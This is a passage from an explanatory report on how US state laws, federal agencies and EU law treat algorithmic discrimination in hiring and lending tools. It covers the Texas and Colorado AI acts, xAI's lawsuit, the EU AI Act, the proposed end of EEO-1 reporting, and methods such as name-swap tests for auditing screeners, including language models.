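The settlement required Earnest to pay and to change how it built and supervised its models. The company had to adopt written policies for the models, appoint an oversight team, keep an inventory of its algorithms, test them for unfair disparities, and report to the attorney general. CFPB examiners had demanded similar measures from card lenders six months earlier, so one state took over some of the work federal regulators were giving up.

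Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, which rested partly on ECOA and partly on the state's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ECOA claim is weaker since the CFPB changed Regulation B. The state claim doesn't depend on that rule, but it treats a disparity as a kind of unfairness, much as the FTC once did. A lender could cite a federal court in Texas that rejected this reasoning when the CFPB used it, but Massachusetts courts needn't follow that court's reading of a federal statute when they interpret their own.

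### Texas and the question of intent

Texas took the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The act bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The attorney general alone can enforce the act and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem.

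An auditor applying this standard would look for evidence of intent, such as inputs chosen because they correlate with race, or messages about who a tool was meant to exclude. A counterfactual test would also help, although it can't show that anyone meant the tool to treat people differently.

Testing still has some legal value in Texas. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing or an internal review while substantially following the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework. The act doesn't require companies to keep specific records, but the attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, performance measures and monitoring.

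Texas employers still can't ignore selection-rate ratios, because the state's Labor Code has its own disparate impact provision. It copies the Title VII test almost word for word, including the reference to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. The state's AI act added a narrow discrimination ban and left that provision unchanged. The act gives banks more protection, treating a federally insured bank that complies with banking laws as complying with the ban.

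### Colorado's first act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI, then replaced it before it took effect. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Its central rule, according to Byte Back (2026), required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered results as well as intent.

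Deployers also had to carry out impact assessments and maintain a risk management program. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, they could demonstrate reasonable care by following the NIST framework. The act also required companies to report to the attorney general any discrimination they discovered. It would have come closer than any other state's law to requiring audits for disparities, because a company can hardly manage the risk of a differential impact without measuring it.

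When Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* recounts, and he set up a working group to revise it. In May 2025 Colorado officials asked for a delay, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* later cited that request against the state. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the act's duty of care, impact assessments and duty to report discrimination.

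### What replaced it

The new act covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about employment, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care or government benefits. A tool does this if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. Goodwin thinks this threshold may be lower than the old act's. The new act drops the old act's exemptions for banks and credit unions.

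From January 1, 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a deployer to:

- give clear notice before using the tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice or a link close to the application form
- explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and say how the person can find out the tool's name, version and vendor and the sources of the personal data it used
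- let the person correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider
- keep the records needed to show compliance for three years after the decision.

The human reviewer must have authority to override the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions. A rejected applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but not argue that a score of 55 should have been 65.

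Vendors must describe to their customers the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. A lender doesn't need to send a second notice if the rejection notice required by federal credit law also meets Colorado's standards.

Colorado's new act does not require anyone to compare groups. If a screening tool rejected Black applicants twice as often as white applicants, its owner could still comply fully by notifying each rejected applicant individually. Anyone who wants to challenge the disparity has to use the state's older civil rights law, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which the new act leaves in force. Complying with the new act is not a defense to a claim under the older law.

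In discrimination cases, the new act requires courts to divide liability between the vendor and the deployer according to each one's share of the fault. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the vendor intended. The act also voids contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other side, though either company can still buy insurance. If a court awards $500,000 to rejected applicants and finds the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $300,000 and the employer owes $200,000, even if their contract requires the vendor to cover the employer's share.

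Goodwin argues that this will revive much of the testing that the repeal removed, because each company will want to prove that it took care. A vendor that can't pass on its own liability does have more reason to look for problems, but this incentive depends on people bringing discrimination claims, and the new act gives them no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, and must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation until that rule expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one employee. New York City got poor results when it tried to enforce its audit law with no new money.

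### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left several details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The first draft came out on August 11, 2026. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, it specified what a rejected applicant must be told and who is qualified to conduct a human review, and it included two alternative tests for when a tool materially influences a decision. The department chose one of the tests in an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

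Businesses objected most to the interim draft's presumption that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently agrees with the tool would trigger it. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Only the company knows whether the review was independent, so it makes sense for the company to prove it.

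The interim draft would also let rejected applicants obtain the score or rank the tool gave them. The Chamber warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. Access to scores would be a real change for applicants, but it would help less with proving a disparity. Only people with an adverse outcome would have this right, so a lawyer who collected hundreds of scores would still have none from applicants who passed and couldn't calculate a selection rate.

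Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the October hearing. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply. The department said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind future enforcement. A new attorney general takes office in January 2027 and could take a different view.

### xAI's lawsuit

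xAI, the company that develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 act on April 9, 2026, about five weeks before its repeal. The company claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also relied on the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. For the last of these it cited the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

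The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it argued that the act compels discrimination because companies facing liability for disparities would adjust their systems to remove them, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This is the familiar argument that disparate impact liability produces quotas, here made against a state law. The government also objected to the exemption, alleging that it authorizes discrimination.

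On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that still protects companies. The attorney general may not investigate or sue over violations of the 2024 act, "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from that legislative session, if they occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. By mid-November, the rules were still unfinished and the docket showed no such request.

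The replacement act will therefore have no enforcer for at least the first weeks after it takes effect on January 1. If the state adopted its rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file, and the court would then need time to decide. A violation during that period seems to stay exempt afterward, because the order covers the date of the violation as well as the date of any investigation. The order binds only the attorney general, so it doesn't stop a rejected applicant from suing under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act.

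The repeal also removed the provisions that xAI's strongest equal protection arguments targeted. The new act has no duty to prevent disparities and no exemption for diversity. xAI is left to challenge mostly compulsory disclosure, which the First Amendment limits less strictly when the information is factual and uncontroversial.

### Federal pressure on the states

The Justice Department's move was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Executive Order 14365, according to National Law Review. President Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It singled out Colorado's 2024 act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. The FTC's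 accuracy statement came from the same order.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. In Colorado, the court let the United States intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows this in equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

Executive Order 14281, the earlier order against disparate impact, told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws generally, including those unrelated to AI. But Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. ECOA preserves state credit laws that aren't inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not declare a state law inconsistent if the law gives applicants greater protection. The government is therefore more likely to rely on the Constitution, as it did in Colorado. A Supreme Court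 ruling that disparate impact liability violates equal protection would threaten New Jersey's and California's rules as much as it would threaten Title VII.

Congress could override state laws more directly. The administration published a legislative framework for AI in March 2026, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links it to the administration's broader campaign against state regulation. One House bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would suspend many state AI laws for five years. Democrats have introduced an opposing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithms with an unjustified disparate impact and require independent audits. Congress has not enacted either bill.

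The effect of any federal bill on these state laws would depend on its wording. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 had an exception for generally applicable laws. A similar exception would protect New Jersey's rules and the Texas Labor Code, which apply to both paper tests and software. Illinois's amendment and Colorado's new act would be the most exposed because they apply specifically to AI or automated tools. The exception's application to California's rules would be disputed, because they concern automated systems but interpret a general civil rights statute.

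### One screener in five states

Suppose the insurance company in the earlier example uses its résumé screener for claims adjuster jobs in all five states, with a ratio of 0.70 in each. As before, it has a validity study of 180 adjusters. It also has a retrained version that it hasn't adopted, which has a ratio of 0.83 and a correlation with job ratings only 0.01 lower. Title VII applies in all five states, and the state laws below apply in addition to it.

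In California, the ratio and the large sample would probably be enough to start a case, and the study would be the company's defense. The retrained version weakens that defense. With only 180 adjusters, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.14, so the company couldn't show that the retrained version's loss of 0.01 is real. The applicant would argue that the retrained version works equally well and that the company tested its tool and ignored the result. If the company had switched to the retrained version, the same audit would help its defense.

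A New Jersey court would consider much the same issue by asking whether the alternative was equally effective, but would put less emphasis on the audit itself. In Illinois the company would raise the same defense, but the court might not accept it because the AI amendment doesn't mention one. The company could also violate the Illinois law by failing to give notice, even if its impact ratio were 1.

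In Colorado, the screener would fall under the act from January 1, because recruiters never read résumés that score below 60. The company might point out that the interim rules accept consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebutting the presumption of influence. That exception makes more sense for a rule such as a required license than for a pass mark on the tool's own score, because that score is the influence in question. The company would have to explain the decision to each rejected applicant but wouldn't have to mention the 0.70. A discrimination claim under the older state law would be a separate matter, and the vendor might share the cost.

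In Texas, the attorney general couldn't win a case under the state's AI act with the impact ratio alone, but a job applicant could still use the ratio as evidence in a claim under the state Labor Code.

| State | Testing | Records | Disclosure | What the company must be ready to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required, but its presence or absence is evidence | Applications, criteria and tool data for four years | None under the employment rules; privacy rules add notices for some tools from January 2027 | The disparity, by business necessity and the lack of an equally good alternative |
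| New Jersey | Not required | No special rule for automated tools | None | The disparity, by a substantial, legitimate interest and the lack of an equally effective alternative |
| Illinois | Not required | None in the AI amendment | Notice that the employer uses AI | The tool's effect, probably by the Title VII test; any use of zip codes |
| Colorado (from January 1, 2027) | Not required | Compliance records for three years | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Its notices and reviews, to the attorney general; discrimination claims under the older law |
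| Texas | Not required, but can support a defense | None in the AI act | None for private employers | Its intent under the AI act; the disparity under the Labor Code |

The privacy rules in the California row cover fewer businesses than the employment rules. They start on the same day as Colorado's act but have a very different threshold (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

A company operating in all five states would save itself trouble by keeping one file that meets California's standard, with four years of data, a validity study and a dated record of what it did about each test result. It would then need to add the notices for Illinois and Colorado. The file would also help in Texas, where the Labor Code puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer.

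## What European Union law asks of the same tools

If the insurance company in the earlier example used its résumé screener in Dublin or Madrid, European Union law on indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact, would cover the screener's results. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for how vendors build and document such tools and how employers and lenders use them. Data protection law limits what all these companies can do with personal data, including the data an auditor needs.

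### Indirect discrimination

A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts people from a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that disproportionately rejects application letters from people of one ethnicity. EU directives, which member states write into their own laws, ban indirect discrimination based on race or sex at work and in services such as credit. The ban for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only work.

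The directives don't set a size for the disadvantage, so EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered how big the gap must be. Under a British rule, workers were protected against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, although women were about 1.4 times as likely as men to miss out. The Court said these figures alone did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, which was its test at the time. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time, and left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords then found by a majority that the gap was big enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

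The directives have since adopted the looser phrase "particular disadvantage", and they let member states accept any kind of evidence for it. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Greek police academy had rejected a woman who was 1.68 meters tall because the minimum for both sexes was 1.70. The Court of Justice relied on a Greek court's finding that far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 meters, and didn't ask for percentages. It accepted that the police needed an effective force, but doubted that a height limit was a suitable or necessary way to get one, because directing traffic doesn't take much strength, tall people aren't always fit, and the police could test candidates' fitness directly. The reasoning is close to that of *Griggs*, which involved a diploma requirement.

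EU and US law differ in who has to prove what. Under Title VII's three-step test, the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the EU, once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must show that its rule is necessary, which includes showing that a less discriminatory rule wouldn't be enough.

A European court can also weigh the harm against the aim, a final step that Title VII lacks. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The Court of Justice said that even if no other measure would prevent tampering as effectively, the disadvantage to residents must not be out of proportion to the company's aims.

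The insurer would therefore have trouble defending its screener in Madrid. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, the retrained version's tiny loss of validity would be enough reason to keep the original. A Spanish court could decide that such a small loss doesn't justify rejecting so many more Black applicants.

This flexibility creates uncertainty. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a "standard" than to a "rule", and warns that this kind of discrimination can stay hidden. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. Because there is no legal pass mark, a vendor can't retrain its model until it reaches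 one, but a careful employer also can't know in advance whether a ratio of 0.85 is legally safe.

### The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit tools

The AI Act applies whether or not anyone complains. It classifies AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives job matching and ranking tools as an example. Tools that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the provider.

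Article 10 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the vendor to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the place where customers will use the tool. A vendor that trained its screener on American résumés would need evidence that it works for Spanish ones.

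This differs from calculating an adverse impact ratio. Before the tool has screened any applicants, a vendor might discover that managers in the training records gave women unfairly low ratings, or that the records include hardly anyone over 55. But the vendor could miss a gap that appears only among real applicants, as pymetrics seems to have done.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally bans companies from using sensitive data such as race, health, religion or sexual orientation, so European vendors have had much the same problem as American lenders under Regulation B. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so gaps between those groups are easier to test for.

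The original AI Act contained an exception for vendors of high-risk tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting it to what is strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and the final text does so. A company that relies on the exception must:

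- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work
- limit re-use of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from all other parties
- delete it after correcting the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends
- record why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing could make a New York-style audit difficult, because that audit depends on an independent auditor who sees applicants' data. Estimating race from surnames and addresses probably wouldn't avoid the conditions, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but explicitly doesn't require them to.

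The vendor must keep a technical file on the tool for regulators. Annex IV lists the required contents, including what the model optimizes, where its data came from, any trade-offs the vendor made to comply, and the tool's accuracy for specific groups. The vendor must also describe how it measured "potentially discriminatory impacts", explain why its performance metrics suit the tool, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Vendors of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor, and don't have to publish the file.

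National equality bodies, the agencies that deal with discrimination, can obtain the documents they need for their work through the regulator that supervises the tool. This may be the most useful part of the Act for rejected applicants, who have no right to see an employer's selection rates.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must declare that level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A credit scoring vendor could therefore tell banks that its model's AUC is 0.78 and argue that separate figures for women and men belong only in the technical file.

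**Human oversight.** The vendor must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override its output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and analyze the patterns. The insurer's process is hard to reconcile with these rules because its recruiters never open a résumé that scores below 60, so nobody sees the cases that might need an override.

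Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk tool will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs. They then report the results to the regulator. Banks must do this for credit scoring. The duty otherwise covers mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so an insurer using a tool to recruit its own staff is exempt.

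### No metric, no pass mark and a later start

The AI Act doesn't name a fairness metric or a threshold, so a vendor could measure discriminatory impact by comparing selection rates, error rates or calibration, which can give conflicting results for the same tool. *It's complicated* (2025) describes the Act as combining traditional discrimination law with machine learning's concepts of fairness, and treats the relationship between them as unresolved. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) includes among the pressing questions which biases lead to discriminatory models and what evidence would show that a company has tried hard enough to find and correct them.

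Harmonized standards should eventually answer some of this. European standards bodies write these technical specifications, and regulators presume that a company complies with the matching parts of the Act if it follows one that the EU has formally published. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

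The standards may not include a threshold for bias. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from the network of equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among its members' open challenges. Even if a standard set a threshold, a vendor that met it would gain a presumption of conformity only under the AI Act. A court hearing an indirect discrimination claim would still make its own assessment.

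The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to hiring and credit tools from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, partly because the standards were late. Tools already on the market by then are exempt unless the vendor significantly changes their design, and the vendor can keep selling an unchanged model to new customers. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

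The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining a model is a significant change. If it is, a vendor that retrained an old screener in 2028 to narrow a racial gap would take on all the duties, while a competitor that did nothing about the same gap would avoid them.

### Credit scores after SCHUFA

Until December 2027, the main EU limits on a biased credit model are discrimination law and the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or they explicitly consent.

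SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender turned the applicant down. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the bureau outlined its method but refused to disclose how it weighted the inputs, calling that a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the lender would have to explain a score it didn't understand, while the bureau, which did understand it, would have no duty to explain it. A bureau whose scores are used this way now needs one of the three legal grounds. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people contest the score and have a human review it.

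A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court decides what it must disclose. A new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, also gives borrowers a right to human review and keeps sensitive data out of credit assessments.

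These rights help a person who has a wrong entry in their credit file. They are much less useful for finding a disparity, since each borrower learns only about their own score. A recital in the GDPR's non-binding preamble calls for statistical procedures that prevent discriminatory effects, and the Court cited it in the SCHUFA case. But neither ruling requires a lender to compare approval rates between groups.

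The SCHUFA reasoning probably applies to hiring too. If an employer rejects everyone below a vendor's score of 60, the vendor may be making automated decisions about people it has no contract with.

### Whether one file would work in both places

Some guidance merges the two systems. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) combines the AI Act, EU discrimination law, EEOC guidance and New York City's audit law into one set of expectations for human resources software. The evidence used in the two systems overlaps less than this suggests, as a vendor would find if it offered a European regulator or court the kind of ratio report that Local Law 144 requires.

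| EU requirement | What the ratio report would contribute |
|---|---|
| Defending an indirect discrimination claim | Little. A low ratio helps the applicant, and a high one doesn't guarantee the defense |
| Examining data for bias | Little, because it measures results and not the training data |
| Technical file | One measure of discriminatory impact, if the vendor can explain why it suits the tool |
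| Declaring accuracy | Nothing |
| Human oversight | Nothing |
| Impact assessment for credit scoring | Some support for the description of who might be harmed |

The report would also compare the wrong groups. American forms count people of Turkish or Moroccan origin as white and have no category for Roma, so a tool that rejected all three groups could still have a ratio near 1. New York's law leaves out age, disability and religion, which EU law covers in hiring. If the jobs and applicants were similar, a US validation study would be more useful in Europe than the ratios, because it is evidence of the tool's accuracy and of whether the tool is an appropriate means to its aim.

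An EU technical file could both help and hurt a US defendant. A plaintiff's lawyer would want its signed reports on accuracy and discriminatory impact by group, and can usually demand the file during a lawsuit if the defendant has a copy. Figures for applicants in Madrid would prove little by themselves, since Title VII mostly doesn't protect those applicants. But a record that the vendor had rejected a version with a smaller gap between groups could help prove the third step of the plaintiff's case.

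The file would give an employer limited help in showing business necessity in hiring, because the employer must justify the tool for the position in question and the vendor's file covers the tool in general. If the vendor measured accuracy by how often its screener agreed with recruiters' past choices, a high figure would show only that the screener imitates recruiters. A lender could use the file almost directly, since accuracy in credit already means predicting default. The file would help an employer most in California, because bias testing counts as evidence there even if the employer did it for a European regulator.

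Vendors that sell in both markets face a further difficulty with race data. US rules call for employers to keep records of applicants' race and sex, while Article 4a requires companies to delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. By the time a US case came to trial, a vendor might have deleted the European data behind its test reports, so neither side could recalculate the reported ratios.

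## What can be measured without the doctrine

Federal agencies are cutting back both the doctrine and some of the rules that lead employers and lenders to record people's race and sex.

### The proposal to end the EEO-1

Since 1966, large private employers have had to report to the EEOC each year how many men and women, and how many people of each race or ethnicity, they employ in each of ten broad job categories. The form, called the EEO-1, applies to employers with at least 100 staff, about 110,000 of them. On July 21, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it, along with similar reports from unions, state and local governments and schools. Chair Andrea Lucas and Commissioner Brittany Panuccio voted in favor and Kalpana Kotagal against (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*).

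The EEOC gives four main reasons in its notice:

- Employers may think the agency will pursue anyone with unbalanced numbers, and may discriminate in order to balance them. An employer whose numbers look balanced may wrongly assume that it is obeying the law.
- A federal rule that makes employers sort their staff by race is itself a racial classification, so the Constitution requires a compelling purpose and a narrow design. The agency doubts that the reports have either, since many filers face no charge of discrimination in a given year.
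- The categories are arbitrary. Some forms in the early 1970s counted people of Southeast Asian origin as white, and the 1978 form counted them as Asian.
- Ending the reports would save $278 million a year.

If courts accepted the constitutional argument, federal mortgage data would face the same challenge, because lenders have to record race for those too.

The savings estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. It includes $273 million for the time employers spend on the EEO-1, and 98% of those hours come from assuming that a company with many sites spends two and a half hours on each site's report. A retail chain that exports 500 site reports from one payroll system probably spends less. If every employer filed a single company-wide report, in the 45 minutes that the agency allows for a one-site business, the hours would fall by more than 98%, which is a reason to drop the site reports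 and keep the rest.

Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights criticized the EEOC's move to stop collecting demographic data from employers, saying, "If you cannot measure problems, you cannot address them" (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations (Olson and Savage 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). The agency answers that it can still demand records from an employer it is investigating. But it now closes charges that rest only on disparate impact, so it is unlikely to use that power to find out whether a screener rejects one group more often than another.

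The comment period closed on August 24, and the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Until it does, the duty to file remains (Employment Law Worldview, 2026). But the agency did not open this year's collection in May as expected, and employers would probably not have to file in 2026, according to Brightmine's *EEO-1 Reporting Likely to End* (2026). Someone could sue to force the collection, as happened when the first Trump administration tried to stop gathering pay data (Littler's *EEOC Filing Signals Likely End of EEO-1 Reporting*).

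The EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so it can't be used to calculate an adverse impact ratio. Employers can use it as a benchmark. Suppose 8% of the insurer's staff in one job category are Black. If the figure for other insurers in the region is 9%, the company has little to explain, but if it is 20%, the company has good reason to look at its hiring. The company can't get the regional figure from its own payroll. Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* quotes a group of former federal officials who call such industry data "early-warning signals". The signal is crude because the ten job categories combine very different jobs, but a company that doesn't ask applicants about race may have no other.

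A Colorado law passed this year requires employers with at least 100 workers, starting in July 2027, to send the state the same workforce demographic data that the federal form collects, even if that form disappears. Several other states and New York City have some form of workforce reporting, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*. These data could support state benchmarks, but not a national one.

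### Why an employer might stop asking applicants

Employers can still lawfully ask applicants for their race and sex. Paretti and colleagues advise them to make answering voluntary, keep the answers away from anyone making a decision, and analyze them only under the direction of lawyers. But the reasons to ask are getting weaker. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines' recordkeeping rules, and its EEO-1 proposal would stop requiring apprenticeship programs to record applicants' race and sex, though they would still have to list applicants in the order they applied.

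Asking job applicants their race creates legal risk, because lawyers for rejected applicants of any race could use the answers. An employer that needs race data only for a state workforce report can avoid most of this risk by asking people on their first day at work instead.

If the insurer had race data only for the people it hired, it would know that it had hired 60 white and 18 Black claims adjusters. The 23% Black share of those hires would look unremarkable. The insurer would not know that 25% of the 1,600 white and Black applicants were Black, or that the screener passed Black applicants at 70% of the white rate, because both calculations require the race of the rejected applicants.

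An employer could also keep the form but get fewer answers. If only one in ten of those 1,600 applicants filled it in, the insurer might see 60 of 120 white applicants and 14 of 40 Black applicants pass the screener. The ratio would still be 0.70, but z would drop from 5.2 to 1.6, so the auditor would have to report that the gap could be due to chance. The auditor could estimate the missing data from names and addresses, but this would bring in all the distortions that race proxies cause in lending audits.

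### Loan data

In 2010 Congress told the CFPB to gather information on small-business credit applications, including the owners' race, ethnicity and sex. The bureau took until 2023 to write the rule. Lenders were about to start collecting this data for the first time, but none has yet had to file a report under the rule.

In November 2025 the bureau proposed limiting the rule to lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100, and to borrowers with annual revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Lenders would not have to report a loan's price or their reasons for refusing one, and collection would begin in January 2028. An auditor with the narrower data could compare approval rates at the biggest lenders but could not test prices. For smaller lenders, researchers would still need workarounds such as classifying LinkedIn photographs.

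Mortgage data are much better. A statute, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires the reporting, so the CFPB can trim the details that lenders report but can't end it. For each application, most lenders record the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income, the loan amount and the decision, and the government publishes a version of these records. Anyone can therefore calculate a named lender's approval ratio. The public version omits credit scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of a gap those scores would explain, though regulators can. Card, car and personal lenders report nothing comparable.

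### One useless rule and six measures

Suppose a screener rejects only applicants who have been out of work for more than a year. If 20% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B have been out of work that long, the selection rates are 80% and 60%, and the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.75.

Suppose also that 70% of applicants in each group would do the job well, whether or not they have an employment gap. The employer doesn't know this. Here is what an auditor would find with each measure, and what the auditor would need.

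| Measure | Applicants' group needed? | Later performance needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual test | No | No | No decision changes |
| Error-rate gap | Yes | Yes, including for people the screener rejected | 20 percentage points |
| Calibration by group | Yes | Yes, for people who passed | No difference |
| Validity by group | Yes | Yes, for staff with and without gaps | The rule predicts nothing in either group |
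| Individual explanation | No | No | "Employment gap" |

### Swapping names

A counterfactual test usually produces a flip rate:

flip rate = matched pairs in which the decision changes / all matched pairs

The auditor needs some applications, a list of names that signal race or sex, and access to the tool. Real applicants don't have to reveal their race or sex, so an employer that collects no demographic data can still run the test. Legally, the results serve as evidence of disparate treatment, and both the administration and its critics want to enforce the ban on disparate treatment.

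If the auditor swapped the names on all 2,000 applications, the flip rate would correctly be zero, because the screener treats two people with the same work history identically. The disparity comes from the work histories, which a name swap doesn't change.

The test can reveal more about tools built on language models. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) ran it on models acting as recruiters, loan officers and medical triage staff. They wrote 48 profiles with no demographic content, 24 of them for hiring, and presented each under six names, signaling a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models (Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B) made 7,909 separate decisions, each with a score. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, and others asked the model to reason step by step or to imagine a debate between an advocate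 and a skeptic.

The main difficulty is that a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model advances a borderline candidate nine times out of ten, two identical applications with the same name will get different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An auditor who doesn't measure this variation first may mistake it for bias.

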